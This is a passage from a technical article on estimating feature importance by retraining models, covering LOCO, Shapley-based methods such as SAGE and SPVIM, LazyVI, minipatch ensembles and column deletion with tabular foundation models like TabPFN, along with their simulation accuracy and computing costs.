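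So a drop in performance after removing a feature does not show that the feature matters, unless the learner is already close to the best predictor or the analyst has ruled out that the feature helps only by changing how the learner fits. The risk of misreading a drop is greatest when the signal is weak and the analyst removes a large group of features. Retuning the smaller model should reduce this risk, since tuning can supply some of the shrinkage that the noise columns provided. A loss of 0.15 from an R² of 0.57 is hard to explain this way, but a small gain in a model that barely predicts could easily be an artefact.

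### Learners against known importances

With real data, nobody knows the true importances, so researchers can check the estimates only in simulations. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran a large simulation in November 2026. They were mainly interested in tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that take labelled rows as input and predict the labels of new rows without training on the task. For these models, "retraining" without a feature means deleting its column from the input.

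They compared two such models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and with the elastic net, a linear regression. The design had 48 scenarios, which combined:

- 200 or 1,000 training cases
- 10 or 50 features
- a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within pairs of related features
- an outcome that was linear in the features, depended on them only above a threshold, followed various curves, or depended only on products of two features.

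In every scenario, 60% of the features were pure noise. The rest included relevant features, redundant partners that shared a relevant feature's role, and proxies that weren't in the formula. The best possible R² was 0.8. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen repeated each scenario 50 times, with 2,000 new test cases each time, and derived the true importances mathematically.

They estimated single-feature and LOCO importance by retraining. For Shapley importance they used SAGE with conditional averaging, which keeps the full model fixed. They ran SAGE with only ten features because 50 would have taken too long. The table gives the average rank correlation between the estimated and true importances, leaving out the pure noise features. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking.

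| Importance and outcome | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature, linear | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Single-feature, curves | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| LOCO, linear | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| LOCO, curves | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| LOCO, products | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | −0.08 |
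| Shapley, linear | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Shapley, curves | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 | −0.04 |
| Shapley, products | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.70 | −0.01 |

The elastic net ranks features best when the outcome is linear and fairly well when the outcome depends on them only above a threshold, but its rankings are nearly useless when the outcome depends on curves or products. For a curved relationship, its importances can be badly wrong and still look precise. Among the flexible learners, the foundation models rank features better than boosted trees for single-feature and LOCO importance. For Shapley importance the differences are mostly small, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen advise caution because SAGE adds its own sampling error. SAGE also used the true distribution of the features, an advantage it wouldn't have in practice.

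Better predictions didn't always lead to better importances. When the outcome depended on products, CatBoost's avoidable prediction error was nearly twice TabPFN-3's. Yet CatBoost was slightly better at picking out the features with a positive LOCO importance, averaging 0.83 against TabPFN-3's 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The gap was larger with 1,000 cases, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9. There, the boosted trees averaged 0.75, while TabPFN-3 scored 0.67 and TabICLv2 scored 0.57.

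The strangest result concerns single-feature importance for products. Each feature in these scenarios is useless alone, like one of the two coins in the earlier example, so every true score is zero. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen added up the absolute values of the estimated scores and divided the total by the outcome's variance:

| Learner | Total of the spurious scores |
|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.007 |
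| TabPFN-3 | 0.07 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.32 |
| CatBoost | 1.7 |
| LightGBM | 2.1 |
| XGBoost | 6.5 |

A model with one useless feature can hardly predict 2,000 new cases better than the average outcome does, but it can do much worse if it has memorised noise, as the one-feature models had. Nearly all of the total of 6.5 times the variance must therefore consist of negative scores.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen suspect that the reused settings hurt the boosted-tree models. Each smaller model kept the number of trees chosen for the full feature set, which could be as high as 1,000 and may be far too many for a single column. The foundation models had no tuned settings to reuse, so part of their advantage may come from the protocol. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen didn't retune the smaller models to test this explanation, but it is plausible. It suggests that reused settings harm single-feature scores more than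 LOCO scores, because the smaller model in LOCO still has 9 of 10 features or 49 of 50.

Negative scores of this size are easy to notice. Overfitting is more misleading when a feature has some predictive value, because it can cancel the feature's real contribution and leave a believable score near zero.

### LOCO as a way to select features

People who use a ranking to choose features also have a practical reason to care whether it holds on different data. *SelectArena*, published in October 2026, compared 15 selection methods on 71 real datasets. Each method had an hour to return a fixed number of features, which five kinds of model then used to predict the outcome. If a method ran out of time, the benchmark filled the remaining places with random features.

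LOCO did poorly in *SelectArena*, which groups it with two methods that search through subsets by adding or removing one feature at a time. The three were the slowest methods, and the features they chose led to weak predictions. The benchmark measured stability by running each method on 25 random resamples of a dataset and checking whether it chose the same features. The search-based methods were only slightly more consistent than random selection. Simple methods such as the F-test, which checks each feature's own association with the outcome, were the most stable.

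The time limit explains part of this. On a leukaemia dataset with very many genes, a model that used only the few genes LOCO selected had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.73 for randomly chosen genes and 0.997 for genes chosen by the F-test. Random replacements would also make a method look unstable, even if it would do well with more time.

But time may not be the whole explanation. On a dataset about customers who cancel a service, when the methods could keep only about one feature in six, LOCO's features gave an AUC of 0.69 and random selection gave 0.66. Adding features one at a time, which also requires repeated retraining, gave 0.88. Redundant features could account for the gap. LOCO gives a low score to both members of a redundant pair, so keeping only the highest-scoring features can discard both, whereas a method that adds features one at a time will take one of them early.

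## What it costs to train so many models

LOCO was among the slowest methods in *SelectArena*, although it uses only the top end of the table. The complete table is far larger, and a reliable score usually takes more than one training. With five cross-validation folds and ten random seeds, every entry takes 50 trainings. If one training lasts a second, a single processor would need the times in the last column:

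| Features | Models for LOCO | Models that leave out up to two features | Models for every subset | Time for every subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 | 14 hours |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 | 1.7 years |
| 30 | 31 | 466 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,700 years |

The models can train in parallel because none depends on another. A thousand processors would finish the 20-feature table in about 15 hours, but the 30-feature table would still take them 1.7 years. Doubling the number of processors allows only one more feature in the same time. Trying 20 settings for every subset would multiply these times by 20. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen avoid this by tuning only once.

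A useful compromise is to leave out each feature on its own and also each pair of features. For 30 features this takes about six and a half hours, and in the earlier example it would reveal that A and B are redundant. It would miss the redundancy among three copies of the same feature, though, because removing any two of them leaves the third.

### Grouping the features

If the 30 features fall into five groups, there are only 2⁵ = 32 subsets of groups. At 50 seconds per subset, training a model on every subset takes about 27 minutes. Williamson and Feng suggest, for example, grouping all the measurements from one medical device.

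The 32 scores don't show which features in a group matter. A group with one useful test and five useless ones can score as high as a group in which all six contribute. If A and B are in the same group, the table also can't show that either could replace the other.

An analyst can recover some of this by splitting one group at a time. Owen values, which keep each group's features together in the order of entry, need only the subsets in which at most one group is partly included. Five groups of six features have 4,992 such subsets, of which 32 include each group fully or not at all, and 5 × 62 × 16 = 4,960 include exactly one group in part. Training all 4,992 models takes about three days. No model uses part of one group with part of another, so the joint effect of two features from different groups can be measured only when at least one of their groups is complete.

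### Sampling the subsets

Shapley importance is an average, so an analyst can estimate it from a sample of subsets. Williamson and Feng do this with a linear regression in which each subset is one row. The outcome is the subset's score, and the inputs are ones and zeros that mark which features it contains. In the example, the row for {A, C} has the inputs 1, 0, 1 and the outcome 0.55. The regression chooses the importances φ so that

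v(∅) + Σ φ(j), summed over the features j in S,

comes as close as possible to v(S). It has to match the scores of the empty set and the full set exactly. Every other subset gets the weight

1 / C(p − 2, |S| − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

When the regression uses all the subsets, its solution is exactly Shapley importance. With three features, the six subsets other than the empty and full sets have equal weights, and the regression again gives 0.232, 0.207 and 0.132. An ordinary regression on all eight scores, which doesn't have to match the scores of the empty and full sets exactly, would give 0.235, 0.210 and 0.135, which add up to 0.58 instead of 0.57.

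The algorithm, which Williamson and Feng call SPVIM (Shapley population variable importance measure), works as follows:

1. Draw γn subsets at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Here n is the number of cases and γ is at least 1.
2. Train a model on each different subset in the sample and on the full set.
3. Score the models on held-out cases or by cross-fitting.
4. Run the regression on the sampled subsets only.

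The estimate has two sources of error. The cases are a sample, so every score is uncertain, and this error would remain even if the analyst trained all 2^p models. The subsets are also a sample, so the average leaves out most of its terms. Williamson and Feng prove that the variance of the estimate is approximately

(V₁ + V₂/γ) / n,

where V₁ comes from the cases and V₂ from the subsets. Because the first part shrinks only as fast as 1/n, there is little point in making the second part shrink faster, and a number of subsets proportional to n is enough. Suppose V₁ and V₂ are equal. With γ = 1 the standard error is 41% larger than with the complete table, and with γ = 4 it is 12% larger.

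V₂ would be zero if each feature added the same amount to the score of every subset, because the regression would then fit perfectly. Redundancy and interactions between features make V₂ larger, so sampling is least precise when the measures of importance disagree most.

With a million cases and 15 features, the rule requires at least a million draws from a table with only 32,768 entries. An analyst who doesn't need the smallest possible standard error can draw fewer.

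### Predicting deaths in intensive care

Williamson and Feng applied SPVIM to 4,000 records from intensive care units to find out which measurements predict death in hospital. They used general descriptors from admission and the minimum, average and maximum of measurements from the first 48 hours. They dropped features that were missing for more than 30% of patients, which left 37. They measured performance by AUC and ran the analysis once with boosted trees and once with neural networks.

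Each analysis trained models on 119 different subsets and took two hours, or about a minute per subset. At that speed, all 137 billion subsets would take around 260,000 years.

However, 119 subsets is surprisingly few. With the published weights, 4,000 draws from 37 features should produce about 3,000 different subsets, and training a model on each would take roughly 50 hours. Either the study drew far fewer subsets than the algorithm requires, or it drew very small and very large subsets more often than the weights specify. The two-hour figure probably understates how long the method takes.

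Both analyses ranked a summary of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for a patient's level of consciousness, as the most important feature. It was the average score for the trees and the maximum score for the networks. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.71 between the two SPVIM rankings, compared with 0.37 for SHAP and 0.39 for LIME, a method that fits a simple model around each prediction.

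Williamson and Feng conclude that SHAP and LIME are poor substitutes for population importance. This seems right, but the trees and the networks may have relied on different features, so the low agreement doesn't show that either method described its model wrongly. The SPVIM confidence intervals were quite wide, so the order of many features remained uncertain.

### Adjusting the full network

Sampling reduces the number of trainings, while other methods make each one cheaper. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, start from the network trained on all the features and estimate how its weights would change without feature j. Their method, LazyVI, has these steps:

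1. Replace feature j with its average in every training case and compute the network's error eᵢ on each case i.
2. For each case, compute gᵢ, the list of rates at which the network's output changes with each of its weights.
3. Find the change in the weights, ω, that minimises (1/n) Σ (eᵢ − ω·gᵢ)² + λ‖ω‖².
4. Add ω to the weights and measure the new network's error on held-out cases.

A small change ω in the weights changes the output by approximately ω·gᵢ, so step 3 computes the change that best corrects the errors. The term with λ keeps the change small. Step 3 is a ridge regression, which a computer can solve directly, without the many rounds of adjustment that training a network takes.

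Stopping after step 1 would be even faster, but it can greatly overstate importance. In one of their simulations, the outcome is 1.5X₁ + 1.2X₂ + X₃ plus noise. If X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9, the LOCO importance of X₁ is 1.5² × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.43. Replacing X₁ with its average and leaving the network unchanged gives 2.25, because the network can't use X₂ to make up for the missing X₁.

Gao and colleagues prove that the LazyVI estimate has the usual statistical precision and valid confidence intervals if the network is wide and the penalty λ is large. The estimates were much less accurate when they applied the same approximation around random weights.

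In a simulation with 1,000 cases and a yes-or-no outcome, LazyVI took 0.6 seconds and retraining took 7.5, and their intervals were about equally accurate. Another test used sea temperatures at 220 locations to predict winter rainfall in the southwestern United States, then removed up to 99% of the locations. LazyVI gave nearly the same errors as retraining, in 1.8 seconds instead of 3.2. A first attempt at Shapley importance ran about five times faster than retraining.

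These networks were small enough to retrain in seconds, so the experiments don't show how well the method works where it would save the most time. For more complicated networks, Gao and colleagues suggest starting from the full network's weights and training only briefly. On images of handwritten digits, a single training step gave almost the same accuracy as full retraining and was about five times faster, but their theory doesn't cover this version.

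### Ensembles with members that never saw the feature

An ensemble can avoid retraining altogether if some of its members never saw the feature. Gan and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2022 called LOCO-MP, where MP stands for "minipatch", a small random selection of both cases and features. Cheng and Zheng (2026), in *LOCO-AdaMP*, describe how it works:

1. Draw thousands of minipatches and train a model on each. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their predictions.
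2. For each case i, average only the members that didn't train on case i, and compute the error on that case.
3. Do the same with only the members that saw neither case i nor feature j.
4. Subtract the error in step 2 from the error in step 3. The average over all cases is the importance of j, and the spread of these differences gives a confidence interval.

No case is used to predict itself, so the method doesn't need a separate test set. Once the ensemble is trained, steps 2 to 4 require only averaging, for any number of features.

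The ensemble itself needs many members. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* recommends enough that every feature appears about 200 times, and every pair of features about 50 times, among the members not trained on a given case. With 500 features, and minipatches that each contain 60 features and half of the cases, its formula gives 6,945 members. Each trains on 6% of the data, so together they process as much data as 417 full trainings. Ordinary LOCO with five-fold cross-fitting, which also tests on every case, would take 2,505. The saving is larger for learners whose running time grows faster than the amount of data.

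The score measures a feature's importance to this ensemble, which can differ from its importance to a model trained on all the columns. Suppose two of the 500 features are exact copies of each other. About 23% of the members are trained on at least one copy, but of the members that lack the first copy, only 12% are trained on the second. Leaving out the first copy therefore weakens the ensemble, and both copies can get a positive score, although ordinary LOCO would give them zero. This may help explain the results of a simulation in the feature-selection paper with 200 cases and 500 correlated features. Ordinary LOCO could hardly distinguish half of the relevant features from noise, while LOCO-MP separated them better. The paper attributes the strength of minipatches with correlated features to a regularising effect of leaving features out.

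Small minipatches are a problem when few features matter. If only five of the 500 are relevant, 53% of the members are trained on none of them, and including their predictions in the average weakens the ensemble. The feature-selection paper therefore samples adaptively. The first round samples all features equally, and later rounds sample each one roughly in proportion to its LOCO score from the round before. The paper caps each feature's probability at 0.8, because a feature that was in every minipatch would leave no members trained without it for comparison.

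Cheng and Zheng found that adaptive sampling substantially improved predictions from 200 cases, and the improvement was larger with 500 features than with 50. Adaptive sampling also complicates the confidence intervals, because the same cases determine both which features the ensemble samples and how important those features appear. Cheng and Zheng prove that the intervals are still valid in large samples under mild conditions. In a study of gene activity and Alzheimer's disease, their version predicted better than existing methods, identified more plausible genes, and gave more stable results.

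### Retraining by deleting a column

With a tabular foundation model, retraining without a feature only means deleting its column and running the network again. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) used this in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* to compute LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) with an early version of TabPFN. They note that LOCO is usually not feasible for large networks of this type, because each removal would require training the network again.

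They also compared the cost of two ways to compute Shapley values for individual predictions. One deletes the columns outside each subset, and the other keeps the full context and fills in the missing values from other rows, as the standard SHAP software does. Let n be the number of labelled rows, k the number of rows to explain, M the number of subsets and L the number of filled-in versions of each row. Apart from constant factors, the costs are:

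- **Deleting columns:** M(n² + nk)
- **Filling in values:** n² + nkML

The n² term comes from the network comparing the labelled rows with one another. It repeats this comparison for every subset when columns are deleted, but does it only once when the context stays the same. If k equals n, the amount of computation is 2Mn² for deleting columns and (1 + ML)n² for filling them in, so deleting takes less once L is at least 2. With M = 100 subsets and L = 25 filled-in versions, deleting takes about a twelfth as much computation.

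Rundel and colleagues tested this on three datasets with six features each. For the same amount of computation, deleting columns almost always came closer to the exact Shapley values than filling in values did. The test somewhat favours deleting columns, because their paper defines the exact values by retraining, and filling in values can't be expected to reach them when the features are correlated.

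### Explaining another model with a foundation model

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used column deletion to explain models other than TabPFN. One way to do conditional averaging is to train a new model to predict the original model's output from the columns in a subset S. They used TabPFN for this on every subset, so the helper model changed while the model being explained stayed fixed.

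One experiment used a model for abalones, a kind of sea snail, with eight features and therefore 256 subsets. TabPFN's error was 3.3% lower than the previous best method's, and the running time fell from about 12 hours to 4 minutes. These times overstate TabPFN's advantage, because it ran on a graphics processor and the older method ran on an ordinary one. A simpler regression of the same type as the model being explained also took less than four minutes on an ordinary processor, and its error was only about 4% higher than TabPFN's.

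TabPFN did worse at explaining models whose predictions change in jumps. For a random forest that predicts wine quality, Olsen and Christensen describe it as slightly worse than tree-based methods, but its lowest error was 0.129, against 0.071 for separately trained random forests. Those forests took over nine hours, while TabPFN took 29 minutes. On census data with 14 features, and therefore 16,384 subsets, TabPFN took three days and a competing method took 35 days. TabPFN was again less accurate than the tree-based methods. Running the network once per subset instead of averaging eight runs cut its time from three days to about 11 hours, with almost no loss of accuracy.

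They also tried keeping the full context and marking the unwanted features as missing only in the rows to predict. For the abalone model with seven features, this raised the error from about 1.1 to 5 or more. They suspect that TabPFN saw few completely empty columns during its pretraining. Including rows with empty columns in the context helped considerably, but made the context larger and each run slower. Deleting unwanted columns is therefore better than marking them as missing, even though TabPFN accepts missing values.

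### How large the table can be

Rundel and colleagues worked with a recommended maximum of 1,024 labelled rows. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, says the version released in September 2026 can handle a million rows and 6,000 features. The previous version, introduced in May in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), performed best with up to a million rows at 200 features, or 100,000 rows at 2,000 features.

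The practical limit can be lower. Prior Labs caps each context on its hosted service at 200 million cells, according to its documentation, so a dataset with 6,000 columns can have about 33,000 rows. Above 128,000 rows, the running time of TabPFN-3.5 grows with the square of the number of rows, so doubling the rows quadruples the time needed for each column someone deletes.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen found that foundation models recover known importances about as well as boosted trees or better. They are now a sensible default for LOCO and single-feature importance on tables with a few thousand rows and a few dozen columns.

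### Is there still a reason to keep the model fixed?

Computing time was one of the main reasons to explain a trained model without retraining it, but for many datasets this reason no longer applies. An analyst who wants to know what the features contribute in a population of a few thousand patients can delete each column in turn, retrain the model, and compare the scores. Shuffling the columns and reusing a single trained model would save little time and would introduce the extrapolation problem that Hooker and Mentch described. Even in the intensive care study, general-purpose SHAP took about 20 hours, while SPVIM reportedly took two.

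For a single prediction, keeping the model fixed still takes much less computation. With 1,000 labelled rows, one case to explain, 100 subsets and 25 filled-in versions, Rundel and colleagues' formulas give about 100 million units of work for deleting columns and 3.5 million for filling in values. Newer software widens the gap, because it can process the labelled rows once and store the result. Prior Labs reports that this makes SHAP up to 120 times faster for TabPFN-3. Deleting a column changes the context, so the stored result is then of little use.

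Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a foundation model to produce Shapley values along with its predictions. Explaining 50 cases took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 seconds for general-purpose SHAP, and the two sets of values agreed closely. The model predicts somewhat less well than TabPFN, with an average AUC of 0.848 compared with 0.872, and it explains only its own predictions.

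Cost was never the only reason to avoid retraining, which also wouldn't answer the loan applicant's question about the bank's own model. The same is true if the bank uses a foundation model. Deleting the income column leaves the network's weights unchanged, but the bank made its decision with income in the context.

### What stays exponential

None of these methods reduces the number of subsets. A method that is ten times faster can handle only about three more features in the same time. In Olsen and Christensen's census example, the fastest accurate version took about 2.4 seconds per subset. At that speed, 20 features would take about a month and 30 features about 80 years, even if the time per subset did not increase with the number of features.

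The amount of training needed depends on the importance measure. LOCO and single-feature importance need about one model per feature, so the problem almost entirely disappears if retraining takes little compute. An exact Shapley importance requires a model for every subset, but a sample of subsets gives an estimate with a known error.

Largest-gain importance is harder to estimate by sampling because it depends on a single extreme entry. Suppose there are 20 features, and one of them helps only when ten particular others are present. If a random subset includes each of the other 19 features with probability one half, it contains all ten with probability 1 in 1,024. A sample of 500 subsets would contain no such subset about 61% of the time, and the feature would then get an importance of zero. With exact scores, a sample can underestimate the largest gain but can't overestimate it. With noisy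 scores it can do either, and drawing more subsets reduces the underestimation but makes the overestimation worse.
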